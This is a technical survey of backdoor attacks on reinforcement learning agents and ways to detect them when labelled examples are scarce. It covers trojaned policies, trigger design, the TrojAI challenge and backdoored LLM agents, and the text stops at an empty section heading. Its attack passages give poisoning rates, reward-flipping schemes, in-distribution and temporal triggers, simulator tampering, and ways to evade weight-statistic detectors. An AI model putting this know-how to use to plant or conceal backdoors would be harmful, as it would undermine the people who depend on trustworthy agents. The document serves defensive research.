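# Detecting backdoored reinforcement learning policies when labelled examples are scarce or missing

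## Backdoored policies and the labels a defender may have

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a neural network, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. Someone with access to this training can give the agent a hidden second behaviour, known as a backdoor or Trojan. The agent then does its job until a particular signal, the trigger, appears, and then does what the attacker chose. The direct way to find such agents is to train a classifier on examples already labelled clean or backdoored, but a person who has just bought an agent from a stranger generally has no such examples.

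### How a backdoor gets into a policy

For example, an agent in a small grid world starts in the top-left corner and must reach a green square in the bottom-right. A line of lava with a single gap crosses the grid between them, and stepping into the lava ends the run. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes a world of this kind.

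The state is the full arrangement, including where the lava is, where the agent stands and which way it faces. The agent receives only part of this as its observation, which here is the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it. It then picks an action (forward, turn left or turn right). The reward is zero except when the agent reaches the green square, when it is 1 − 0.9t/T, where t is the number of steps taken so far and T is the most that a run allows. With T at 100, an agent that arrives at step 20 gets a reward of 0.82, and one that arrives at step 80 gets 0.28. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, and a trajectory is the record of one run's observations, actions and rewards in order.

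The reward is the agent's only guide to what counts as doing well, so an attacker who can change it in chosen circumstances can teach the agent a second task. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) did this in a lava world by adding three lava squares to the grid, which in some layouts met the main line of lava to form a cross or a T. When that shape was in view, the reward function rewarded the agent only for stepping into one of the shape's lava squares. Otherwise the reward was unchanged. They treat this as ordinary multi-task learning, with clean and triggered environments running side by side, and report that training often succeeded when 10 to 20 per cent of the experience was triggered. The trained lava agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 runs without the trigger, and walked into the trigger pattern in 94 of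 100 runs with it.

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration on six Atari games. The trigger was a patch of three by three pixels in the upper left corner of the screen. In the targeted version of the attack, the agent earned +1 for taking the attacker's chosen action on a patched screen and −1 for taking any other. The penalty matters as much as the reward because the training algorithm strengthens an action according to its advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and V is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take in that state. If every action on a patched screen earned +1, V would rise together with Q and the chosen action would gain no advantage over the others.

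An attacker who runs the training can also force the agent to take the chosen action on half of the patched states and a different action on the rest, so that it gets experience of both. A weaker attacker, who only supplies the environment, edits observations and rewards and waits for the agent to try the chosen action on its own. Both versions worked. For the targeted attacks, poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025 per cent) was enough, and the resulting agents took the chosen action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the patch was present.

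Later work shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the reward. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, use a simulator that replaces the agent's actions with random ones for a while whenever the trigger is present and the agent does not take the attacker's chosen action.

### The attacker's two aims

A backdoored policy has to do two things. Write B for the backdoored policy, C for a clean policy trained for the same task, M for the behaviour the attacker wants, x for an observation and δ(x) for the same observation with the trigger in it. In the formulation of Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, the attacker wants

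B(x) ≈ C(x) and B(δ(x)) ≈ M(δ(x)).

The attacker wants a backdoored policy to match a clean one on runs without the trigger and to follow the target behaviour on runs with it. Rathbun and colleagues call these aims attack stealth and attack success.

Kiourti and colleagues also require that a clean policy do about equally well whether or not the trigger is present. Without this condition, any disturbance that made every agent perform worse would count as a trigger. For example, in the game Breakout with no trigger patch on the screen, three backdoored agents lasted on average between 621 and 741 states before losing a life, and a clean agent lasted 613. With the patch on every screen, the clean agent lasted 723 states and the backdoored agents lasted 20 to 26.

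The stealth aim can be defined more or less strictly. The formula above compares the actions of the two policies, while Kiourti et al. and Rathbun et al. compare the reward the policies collect. A backdoored agent can earn as much as a clean one while taking a somewhat different route through the grid, so matching rewards do not guarantee matching actions, let alone matching weights. A defender who cannot make the trigger appear has to hope for such differences in actions or weights, because the attacker designed the trigger-free runs to look normal.

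### Patches, patterns and sequences

The pixel patch is the easiest trigger to describe but perhaps the least convenient to use, since the attacker must alter the image somewhere between the camera and the network. Ashcraft and Karra distinguish two kinds of trigger using Ω, the set of observations that the environment can produce. A "simple" trigger is a pattern outside Ω, such as a greyed-out corner of the screen, and an in-distribution trigger is a pattern inside it. The cross of lava is in-distribution because the grid can produce it by itself. An attacker could set off such a trigger by arranging things in the world, without access to the agent's inputs. Checking for strange observations is less useful against these triggers. Ashcraft and Karra hypothesize that they are harder to detect, but their paper does not test this.

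A trigger can also spread over several steps. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) attack an agent that assigns computing jobs to machines in a cloud. Their trigger is a set of conditions on how consecutive readings relate to each other. In one example, the readings 0.42, 0.47, 0.05 and 0.17 activate it. Among other things, the first reading minus the second must be less than 0.01 (here it is −0.05), and the second minus the third must be more than 0.4 (here it is 0.42). No single reading looks unusual. During training, after the last reading of the pattern, the attacker replaced each reward r with 1 − r for a fixed number of steps, at most ten, so the bad behaviour continues after the trigger ends. The attack requires an agent with some memory, and theirs had a recurrent network.

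In two-player games, the sequence can consist of an opponent's movements over tens or hundreds of steps. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats the pixel patch as the special case of a one-step trigger. A trigger's length doesn't determine how natural it is. A cloud customer can send jobs that fit the pattern above and are all legitimate.

### What one label stands for

Policy-level detection means deciding whether a given policy contains a backdoor. Run-time detection means deciding, while the agent acts, whether a backdoor is active. The two tasks need different kinds of labels, which also differ in how hard they are to obtain.

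At the policy level, a labelled example is an entire trained agent known to be clean or backdoored. Each one requires a training run, which took 40 million frames for the lava agent above. At run time, a labelled example is a single step, or a stretch of steps, marked normal or triggered. Normal steps are easy to collect, since a hundred trigger-free runs through a small grid supply a couple of thousand. Triggered steps are harder to get because producing one requires the trigger.

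Having one kind of label does not give a defender the other. A defender who learns that an agent is backdoored, but not what triggers it, still cannot produce a single triggered step. Normal steps from a suspect agent, however many, do not show whether the agent is clean, because a backdoored agent also produces normal steps nearly all the time.

At run time, a detector must also judge each step without access to later steps, as *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) requires. A detector that needs the complete run can explain afterwards why the agent entered lava, but it cannot prevent this.

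### Four situations

Defenders differ in how many labelled examples they have and also in what else they can get at.

| Situation | Labelled examples | What else the defender may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Many labelled policies | Dozens or hundreds of agents, clean and backdoored | The weights of all of them and of the suspect; often the environment and reward function |
| A handful | As few as one clean and one backdoored agent | The same, for fewer agents |
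| Clean examples only | Trigger-free runs, or a policy known to be clean | An environment free of triggers; perhaps the suspect's weights and the reward function |
| None | Nothing | A simulator and the rewards it yields; perhaps the suspect's weights |

The top row mostly describes competitions. TrojAI's four reinforcement learning rounds released between 48 and 238 training agents each, and across the whole programme about half of the models had backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that the organisers deliberately cut these numbers over time, until some rounds supplied only one clean model and one poisoned one, though none of the reinforcement learning rounds went that low. Two examples are enough to adjust a detector based on some other principle, but not to train a classifier from scratch.

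"Clean examples" can mean either the suspect agent's own normal behaviour or a policy known to be clean. Guo and Huang's defender has the first kind, because it can run the agent in a clean environment but cannot see its parameters. The agent's behaviour there is a sensible baseline for detecting changes at run time. Policies known to be clean are scarcer, and they let a defender compare the suspect with another agent.

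When the defender has no labelled examples, Chen and colleagues use reward in place of labels. Their defender has no access to the agent's weights, its training data or any clean data, and must allow for the environment itself being poisoned. The defender can still query the agent, observe states, actions and rewards, and test inputs in a simulator. A sequence of inputs counts as a trigger if it drives the agent's reward down, so the method misses backdoors whose behaviour barely reduces the reward that the defender measures.

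Published comparisons tend not to distinguish these rows. Chen and colleagues tabulate nine defences, including their own, by what each requires. Six need the policy's weights and five need clean data. The table has no column for labels, so a classifier trained on labelled benign and backdoored agents gets the same entry, "clean data required", as methods that need no backdoored agent. Whether a method needs backdoored agents can determine which defence someone chooses.

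The lower two rows mainly describe defenders who did not train the agent themselves. Practitioners take pretrained agents from vendors or public repositories to avoid gathering experience, designing rewards and tuning. Some vendors offer only a query interface, so the defender cannot access the weights either. Other practitioners specify a model and pay a third party to train it, as in Yu and colleagues' attack on the cloud scheduler. Reese and colleagues also consider an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name. In all these cases the defender receives one agent with no label, and the attacker is unlikely to supply a backdoored example for comparison.

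A defender with enough computing power could train some labelled agents. *BehaviorGuard*, by Yu and colleagues, assumes the defender lacks the resources to retrain policies, which is realistic for a large robot controller but less so for a small game. In 2019, Kiourti and colleagues used a machine with four graphics cards to train Atari agents, finishing one about every 2.4 hours. At that rate, a few dozen labelled examples would take several days.

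Whether a buyer has clean examples depends largely on whether it has a trustworthy place to run the agent. A firm with its own test track can collect runs without a trigger, or at least runs in which one is very unlikely. If a firm got its simulator from the agent's supplier, runs that look clean may not be, given what Rathbun and colleagues show a malicious simulator can do.

### Scoring a detector

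A detector usually gives each case a score that is higher for more suspicious cases, and the defender flags everything above a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of clean cases flagged, and the miss rate is the share of backdoored cases not flagged. Suppose three clean agents score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two backdoored agents score 0.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.55 gives a false alarm rate of one in three and a miss rate of one in two. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches both backdoored agents and still flags only one clean agent.

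AUC, short for "area under the curve", compares detectors without setting a threshold. It is the chance that a random backdoored case scores above a random clean one. The five agents above form six pairs of one backdoored and one clean agent. The backdoored agent scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. TrojAI at first ranked its entrants by cross entropy, which adds a very large penalty for a confident mistake, and the teams spent much of their effort calibrating and clipping their probabilities. The organisers later made AUC the main measure because it depends only on how well a detector ranks the cases.

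An AUC over policies and an AUC over time steps are not comparable. Guo and Huang score time steps, so a false alarm rate of 5 per cent means about five false alarms in a clean run of a hundred steps. A detector that scores whole policies would, at the same rate, reject one clean agent in twenty.

Even with a high AUC, the defender also has to choose a threshold. Clean examples are enough to set the false alarm rate. *BehaviorGuard*, for instance, puts its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs, for a false alarm rate of about 5%. Estimating the miss rate, however, requires backdoored examples. Researchers can report the miss rate and the AUC even for methods that use no labels, because they built the backdoored agents themselves. A buyer who applies the same method has to assume that the unknown backdoor resembles the ones in the paper.

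## Training a classifier on labelled trajectories

Suppose a defender has labelled policies, say ten clean and ten backdoored, and a simulator to run them in. The simplest detector is a classifier trained to tell which trajectories come from backdoored policies. It needs no access to weights and no theory of how backdoors work. A few short calculations show why it is still likely to fail, and why more data of the same kind mostly doesn't help.

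### How the method works

The defender runs each labelled policy a few hundred times and gives every run its policy's label, y = 1 for backdoored and y = 0 for clean. The defender then converts each step of a run into a list of numbers. In the lava world that Reese and colleagues describe, an observation is a 7 × 7 × 3 block of integers, or 147 numbers. Three more numbers encode the action and one gives the reward, so a 20-step run becomes a sequence of 20 lists of 151 numbers each.

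A recurrent network processes the lists in order, updating a summary of the run so far after each step, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the list for step t. A last layer turns the final summary into p, the estimated probability that the run came from a backdoored policy. A transformer also estimates p, but compares all the steps with each other at once.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the average cross-entropy loss over all runs, where the loss for each run is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. A run from a backdoored policy has a loss of 0.11 if p is 0.9, and 2.30 if p is 0.1. To judge a new policy, the defender runs it many times and flags it if the average value of p exceeds a threshold.

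### The nearest published detectors

No published work appears to use this method to find backdoored reinforcement learning policies. The TrojAI entrants who trained classifiers on labelled agents used weights or gradients instead of trajectories. The closest design in reinforcement learning comes from *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020), which identifies the algorithm that trained an agent as a first step towards copying it from observation alone. Chen and colleagues trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms and recorded 50 action sequences from each agent, 12,500 in all. They then trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, to classify the sequences. In Cart-Pole, a simple balancing task, it identified the right algorithm for 82.4 per cent of sequences, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A random forest, which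 does not model the order of actions, was right for 44.6 per cent. To classify a new agent, they propose running it several times and taking the most common prediction.

So a list of actions can carry lasting traces of how an agent was trained. This is somewhat encouraging for backdoor detection, since backdoors also come from training. But attackers design backdoors to leave no such traces, which nobody tries to do when designing a training algorithm.

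Supervised backdoor detectors exist for agents that use large language models to carry out tasks by calling software tools. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 traces from six language models, half of them with an active backdoor, and reduced each trace to 51 features such as timings, tool counts and data sizes. A random forest trained on one model's traces classified other traces from the same model with 92.7 per cent accuracy. The backdoors were in planted examples in the agent's context or in tampered tools; Sanna excluded backdoors in the weights. Sanna checked by hand that the trigger had fired in every backdoored trace. The classifier therefore learned to recognise active backdoors, and a defender can only assemble such a training set if they already have the trigger.

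Recent run-time detectors do not use backdoor labels. Guo and Huang also feed trajectories to an LSTM, but train it to predict the final reward of clean runs. *TMT* (2026), a detector for robot policies that follow written instructions, uses only trigger-free runs for fitting and calibration.

### Runs without the trigger are nearly alike

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) treats a backdoored policy as two policies, with the trigger switching between them. When the trigger is absent, only an ordinary, well-trained policy acts. If the attacker's training achieved this exactly, trigger-free runs of clean and backdoored policies would follow the same distribution, and a classifier could not learn to tell them apart. Training is seldom that exact, and Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoored policy's action probabilities shift even without a trigger. A classifier trained on trigger-free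 runs would have to rely on this small difference, which may limit its accuracy.

Let P be the distribution of runs from clean policies and Q the distribution of runs from backdoored ones. The total variation distance between them, e, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of runs. Every classifier with a threshold picks out some set F of runs to flag. It is right about a share Q(F) of backdoored runs and a share 1 − P(F) of clean ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

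[1 + Q(F) − P(F)] / 2 ≤ (1 + e) / 2.

With e = 0.02, the best possible balanced accuracy on a single run is 51 per cent. A larger network or longer training cannot raise this limit, because it applies to every classifier. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) and *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) apply the same relation in reverse, using a trained classifier's accuracy to estimate how far apart two distributions must be.

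*Agent Probing Interaction Policies* (2019) used an LSTM to identify an opposing agent from the sequence of states in a run. The LSTM succeeded in some settings, but its labels were random when nothing guided the probing agent to a place where the opponent could detect it and react. A classifier faces a similar problem with trigger-free runs, since nothing in them provokes the behaviour that distinguishes a backdoored agent.

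*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for a backdoor hidden in tools. The tools insert fragments of an encrypted program into their outputs, and a separate component assembles the program after the run. A classifier trained on labelled runs flagged 99.5 per cent of successful attacks and raised false alarms on about 1 per cent of runs without fragments. Fewer than 1 per cent of those detections came before the first fragment appeared. The fragments are also fairly conspicuous, and Fernandez Arias and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor in its weights may leave no such trace.

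### The trigger seldom appears

A trigger can appear by chance only if the environment can produce it, so a grey patch that never occurs there will not turn up in ordinary runs. If an in-distribution trigger appears with probability p per run, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/10,000, that chance is 9.5 per cent after 1,000 runs, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 30,000 runs.

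The value of p here is only an illustration, and an attacker can choose a rarer trigger. The TrojAI organisers used a cross of five lava squares as the trigger in randomly generated grids. According to Reese and colleagues, they added a way to guarantee that the cross appeared instead of waiting for it to occur by chance, partly so that they could insert the backdoor in a reasonable time. A defender who doesn't know about the cross cannot guarantee that it appears.

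When triggers are rare, the training set may also contain no examples of the backdoored behaviour. Ten backdoored policies with 500 runs each supply 5,000 runs labelled "backdoored". At the same p, the expected number of triggered runs among them is 0.5, and there is a 61 per cent chance that there are none. The network then trains on thousands of runs labelled "backdoored" in which the policy behaves normally.

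If a trigger does appear while the defender is testing a new policy, averaging the scores across runs will probably hide it. If 999 ordinary runs score 0.3 each and the one triggered run scores 1, the average is 0.3007. The defender could use the highest score instead, but a single false alarm would then flag a clean policy as backdoored. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run, a clean policy has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 runs.

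### Ten thousand runs from twenty policies

Twenty policies with 500 runs each give 10,000 runs, which sounds like a decent dataset. But runs from one policy share that policy's habits, such as a preference for turning left or for hugging the wall, and so they partly repeat each other. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people from the same few households. Their correction for k groups of m cases, with correlation ρ between cases in the same group, gives an effective sample size of

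km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With k = 20, m = 500 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 10,000 / 250.5, or about 40 independent examples. Ten runs per policy would give about 36, and 5,000 would still give about 40, because the result cannot exceed k/ρ.

The correction applies to the precision of an average, such as a detector's measured accuracy. An accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 independent test runs, and 6.3 points with 40. The correction is only a rough guide to how well a network will learn. For learning which policies are backdoored, the figure of 40 may even be too high, because all 500 runs of a policy carry the same label and the defender has only 20 separately labelled cases.

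The way the defender splits the data also affects how far the test accuracy can be trusted. Chen, Guo and colleagues trained on a random 80 per cent of their sequences and tested on the rest. With 50 sequences per agent, a typical test sequence had about 40 others from the same agent in the training set, so a network that had only memorised each agent's habits would have scored well. They also tested agents trained with different learning rates, longer training or an extra network layer, and average accuracy was between 71.6 and 80 per cent. Those figures are a better guide to performance on an unfamiliar agent than the 82.4 per cent.

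A backdoor detector should be tested on policies that were entirely held out of its training data. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), which identifies coding agents from their traces, makes the same kind of split by task, training the classifier on four groups of tasks and testing it on the fifth. This changed accuracy by only 0.007, so sharing groups between training and test data does not always inflate a result, but the only way to find out is to make the split. With 20 policies, a five-way split leaves four for each test.

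### Learning the wrong difference

Training with cross-entropy favours any feature that separates the labels, whether or not it relates to the backdoor. Policies differ in random training seed, skill and architecture, and in a small collection one of these may match the labels by chance. For example, in Kiourti and colleagues' Breakout tests without the patch, the clean agent lasted 613 states on average and each of the three backdoored agents lasted at least 621. Labelling every agent above 617 as backdoored classifies all four correctly. But if the four averages were in random order, the clean agent's would be the lowest or highest half of the time, and some cut-off would still separate it from the rest.

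Training on more policies makes such accidents rarer, but a network can use many features. With ten clean and ten backdoored policies, a trait that each policy has or lacks at random has a 1.2 per cent chance of matching at least 16 of the 20 labels, either directly or in reverse. Among 100 such independent traits, the chance that at least one does so is about 70 per cent.

Testing on held-out policies exposes correlations that arose by chance in the training set, but not misleading ones that run through the whole collection. For example, an agent needs memory to respond to a trigger spread over several steps, so a collection might use recurrent networks for all its backdoored agents and none of its clean ones. The held-out agents will show the same split, and the classifier may pass its test by detecting memory. Similarly, if the backdoored agents play slightly worse because they had to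 learn two tasks, the classifier may detect skill instead and label a mediocre clean agent as backdoored.

Work on language model agents suggests that classifiers readily pick up cues of this kind. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a classifier identified the model behind a web-browsing agent from its actions about ten times as often as chance, mostly through timing. After training on traces with added delays, the classifier relied on other features, such as where the agent clicked, so removing one cue does not stop a classifier from finding another.

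Sanna's detector was 92.7 per cent accurate on traces from the language model it was trained on, but only 49.2 per cent accurate, no better than chance, on traces from other models, although the planted backdoors were of the same kinds. Sanna attributes the drop to features that vary between models, especially timing, and concedes that some of the timing differences may come from the providers' servers. Training on pooled data from all six models raised accuracy to 89.8 per cent. This is useful to a defender who has labelled examples from every model in use, but of little help with a model missing from the training data.

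Fernandez Arias and colleagues report their results as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct. One random forest scored 0.686 with measures of text length among its features and 0.116 without them, so it relied mainly on the extra length that encrypted fragments add to outputs. Another classifier, which used statistics of the text itself, scored 0.886 on familiar tasks and 0.891 on new ones, but 0.000 when trained on one set of tools and tested on another. Its AUC in that last test was 0.864, which means it still usually ranked attacked runs above safe ones. Its threshold was wrong, though, and correcting it would take labelled runs from the new tools.

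A new attack can be even harder to detect, because the cue the classifier learned may be missing altogether. If it is, a detector with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent flags the new backdoored policies only as often as clean ones, so it misses 95 per cent of them. Reese and colleagues ran the detectors from each of TrojAI's image-classification rounds on two other rounds. These detectors examined image models, not trajectories. Several that did well on their own round did poorly on others. One team's detectors transferred better in later rounds, as the team saw more kinds of model, so variety in the labelled examples seems to help.

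### More runs, weighting and synthetic examples

Collecting more runs may help, because the limit of 51 per cent applies only to classifying one run at a time. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) bounds accuracy with n samples at one half plus half the total variation distance between the distributions of n samples, and that distance can grow with n.

How fast balanced accuracy grows with the number of runs depends on how backdoored and clean agents differ. If backdoored agents do something in 2 per cent of their runs that clean agents never do, e is 0.02 and 100 runs are enough for a balanced accuracy of 93 per cent. If the only difference is that clean agents pass to the left of an obstacle in 50 per cent of runs and backdoored agents in 52 per cent, e is again 0.02, but 100 runs give about 58 per cent and reaching 84 per cent takes 2,500 runs.

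Even this assumes that all clean agents have the same preference for the left. If the preference varies between agents with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in both groups, accuracy will not exceed about 58 per cent, even with unlimited runs to measure each agent. If the attacker has matched the clean distribution exactly, no number of runs will help.

More runs also raise the chance of encountering the trigger, provided that the environment can produce it. Thirty thousand runs are practical in a small grid world but not for a car on a test track. Extra runs of the same policies don't solve the other two problems, because the effective sample size stays at 40 and the network can still learn the wrong difference. Additional policies would help with both, but someone has to train them, and a defender who trains labelled agents on purpose is using a different method.

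Class weighting multiplies the loss on the rarer class. With 950 clean runs and 50 backdoored ones, a network can reach 95 per cent accuracy by labelling every run clean. A weight of 19 on each backdoored run removes this advantage by making the two classes count equally in the loss. This is useful, but it solves none of the four problems. Weighting does not change the bound of (1 + e)/2, because the bound is on balanced accuracy, which already counts both classes equally. It also adds no triggers or policies, and it does not make a misleading feature more reliable. Sanna used balanced class weights with 599 traces in each class, where they make no difference.

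Backdoors can still be rare in practice when the training data is balanced. Sanna estimates that in a system with 10,000 sessions a day, 1 per cent of them backdoored, the classifier would catch 93 of the 100 backdoored sessions but also flag 703 clean ones, so about one alarm in nine would be real.

Oversampling repeats the rarer examples instead of weighting them. Showing each backdoored run 19 times has the same effect on the total loss as a weight of 19, so the same four problems remain. The share of triggered runs among the backdoored examples also stays the same, because the labels belong to policies and the defender copies a backdoored policy's trigger-free runs along with any triggered ones. Fernandez Arias and colleagues oversampled to roughly equal classes when they fine-tuned a small language model as a detector. The detector scored an F1 of 0.905 on familiar tools, but 0.531 and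 0.639 when they trained it on one set of tools and tested it on the other.

Synthetic interpolation creates new examples between existing ones. The standard technique, SMOTE, takes an example x from the rarer class and a similar example x′, and adds x + λ(x′ − x) for a random λ between 0 and 1. Trajectories do not blend well. A route halfway between one that passes above a lava square and one that passes below it goes through the lava, and no action is halfway between "forward" and "turn left". A defender can avoid impossible runs by interpolating the network's summaries instead of the raw steps, but the new points still lie between known examples. Blending two trigger-free runs does not produce a trigger, and blending runs from two known attacks is unlikely to produce a third attack. The synthetic runs all derive from the same 20 policies, so they do not increase the effective sample size,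 and they keep any misleading feature that the backdoored examples share.

Reese and colleagues made more sensible use of SMOTE by applying it to lists of model settings, to choose which further models to train for their analysis of detectors. Training a model with the chosen settings yields a real new example, but it takes 5 to 10 hours on an A100 graphics card even for the simpler image models.

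## The TrojAI challenge: detection with labelled agents supplied

A defender with labelled agents can examine their weights as well as their trajectories. In the TrojAI challenge, several detectors that read each agent's weights worked very well. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. The organisers prepared 19,264 models, including 1,912 reinforcement learning agents. A defender is unlikely to get much better conditions than these, because the same people trained the labelled and suspect agents by the same methods.

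For each round, the organisers published a labelled training set and kept back a test set and a holdout set. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), the public record of the first reinforcement learning training set, describes a "known percentage" of agents poisoned with a "known trigger". Teams could study the training agents for as long as they liked before submitting a program. NIST ran the program on the hidden agents, using offline machines, and returned a score. Teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours. Because the test agents were hidden, nobody could watch one misbehave and enter the answer by hand.

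The organisers also required models to meet accuracy criteria before release, because early detectors often mistook ordinary errors for backdoors. They released 144 agents for the Colorful Memory round and left out another 396, which either failed the criteria or were surplus. As a result, entrants largely did not have to deal with clean agents that perform poorly, which a buyer might encounter.

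### Four environments and their triggers

| Round | Training agents | Hidden test agents | Trigger | Triggered behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 238 | 238 | A change to every number in the observation | Enters lava |
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 222 | 296 | A cross of five lava squares | Enters a square of the cross |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | 48 | 48 | A pattern of wall colours | Goes to the wrong object |
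| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | 80 | 80 | Moving blocks that hold their positions around the agent | Drives at the obstacle |

LavaWorld is the grid with one line of lava and a single gap. A normal observation contains whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the trigger replaces each number o with ao + b for some fixed a and b. With a = 1 and b = 50, for example, every 1 becomes a 51. The grid never produces such numbers, so an attacker would have to alter the signal between the sensor and the network. While the trigger was present, the agent earned a reward for entering lava and nothing for reaching the green square. (The formula that Reese and colleagues print for this gives 1 − R wherever the normal reward R is positive. It cannot be quite right, because R is zero in lava.)

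Randomized LavaWorld scatters lava squares at random but always leaves a safe path, so the cross is an in-distribution trigger of the kind Ashcraft and Karra proposed. Once the agent had seen the cross, it earned a reward only for stepping into one of the cross's squares. This rule held until the end of the run, even if the cross went out of view.

In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room with an object in it, follows a corridor to a junction, and finds one object to the left and another to the right. It must go to the one that matches the object in the room, which it can no longer see. The wall squares have random colours, and the trigger is a particular pattern of nine squares. With six possible colours, the chance of a given pattern appearing in one run is about one in ten million. After the agent sees the pattern, the reward becomes 1 − R for the rest of the run, so the agent is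 rewarded for choosing the wrong object. The pattern is out of sight by the time the agent reaches either object, so the agent must also remember having seen it. The organisers chose the task because it requires a network with memory, which they thought might make detection harder, but they accept that it requires only a little memory.

Safety Gymnasium replaces the grid with a physics simulation. A small wheeled car has to reach a green target and avoid a red obstacle while teal cubes move around. The car measures the direction and distance of each kind of object by lidar and controls its two wheels independently, so its observations and actions are continuous. The trigger is a formation, such as two cubes that stay on either side of the car as it moves. During training this formation reversed the reward, so the car learned to chase the obstacle when the formation appeared. Reese and colleagues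 compare this to a scene in which some bystanders are malicious and wait to trigger the hidden behaviour.

### Statistics of the weights

The team from the International Computer Science Institute looked for backdoors by summarising the weights of each agent's network. For each layer, they computed simple statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the weights. They also computed properties of the layer as a matrix, including its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. They put each agent's statistics and label in one row of a table.

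They trained a tree-based classifier on this table. A decision tree sorts rows by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the largest weight in the second layer is above 0.8. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees, and a gradient boosting machine adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. To judge a new agent, the defender computes the same statistics and feeds them to the classifier.

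Suppose a tiny layer has the weights 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.2, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.21. If learning a backdoor raised the third weight to 0.9, the largest weight would triple and the standard deviation would rise to 0.45. These changes alone are weak evidence of a backdoor, because clean agents also differ from each other. The labelled agents are used to estimate how large a difference is normal.

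Summary statistics also don't depend on the order of the neurons in a hidden layer, which is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes the order of the agent's weights but not its behaviour. This could mislead a classifier that compares weights position by position, but it doesn't change the mean or standard deviation.

The method reached an AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld and 0.95 on Randomized LavaWorld. Evaluating all the agents took about 10 minutes for LavaWorld and 17 for Randomized LavaWorld. Because the method doesn't run agents in their environments, it isn't limited, as a trajectory classifier is, by how similarly clean and backdoored agents behave when the trigger is absent.

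Reese and colleagues suggest that small networks have fewer weights to spread a backdoor across, so learning it takes larger changes to individual weights. In a test with the dataset and trigger type held fixed, detection got worse as models grew. The two lava rounds are consistent with this. The released files average about 0.3 megabytes for a LavaWorld agent and about 69 for a Randomized LavaWorld agent. But the rounds also have different triggers, which could explain the drop from 0.99 to 0.95. On much larger object-detection networks, the same method scored 0.75.

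A simpler approach did even better on LavaWorld. It ranks weights by how well each separates the labelled agents, keeps the best 1,000, and fits a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted to a probability. Six of its seven configurations had an AUC of 1.00 on LavaWorld, and the seventh had 0.99. On Randomized LavaWorld, its best configuration had an AUC of 0.89, while the leading method, from another team, had 1.0.

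All of these detectors return a probability without explaining it or recovering the trigger, so a buyer who rejects an agent on this basis cannot show the supplier what activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows which statistics the defender uses could also try to keep those statistics within the normal range. The challenge did not test this, since the organisers made the agents by ordinary data poisoning.

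### Histograms and the order of layers

The mean and standard deviation reveal little about the shape of a distribution. A team from the research institute SRI kept more of this information by dividing the range of weights into 100 intervals and counting how many of each layer's weights fell into each interval. They did the same with each layer's eigenvalues, a term that Reese and colleagues also use for singular values.

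Each layer thus supplies a set of histograms, h₁ for the first layer, h₂ for the next, and so on up to h_L. The classifier combines them in a way that ignores their order. In its simplest form, such a classifier computes

p = ρ( [φ(h₁) + φ(h₂) + … + φ(h_L)] / L ),

where φ is a small network that converts each layer's histograms into a shorter list of numbers, and ρ is another that turns the average of those lists into a probability. An average is the same in any order, so shuffling the layers cannot change p. The formula also accepts any number of layers, which helps when a suspect agent has an architecture missing from the training set.

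This classifier scored 0.98 on LavaWorld. The same design scored between 0.67 and 0.88 on four rounds with other kinds of model, and its designers suspect that ignoring the order of layers may discard useful information. Three different summaries of the weights all reached at least 0.98 on LavaWorld, so the classifier's high score there is probably due in part to the round, which seems to have been easy.

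### The Jacobian method on one lava square

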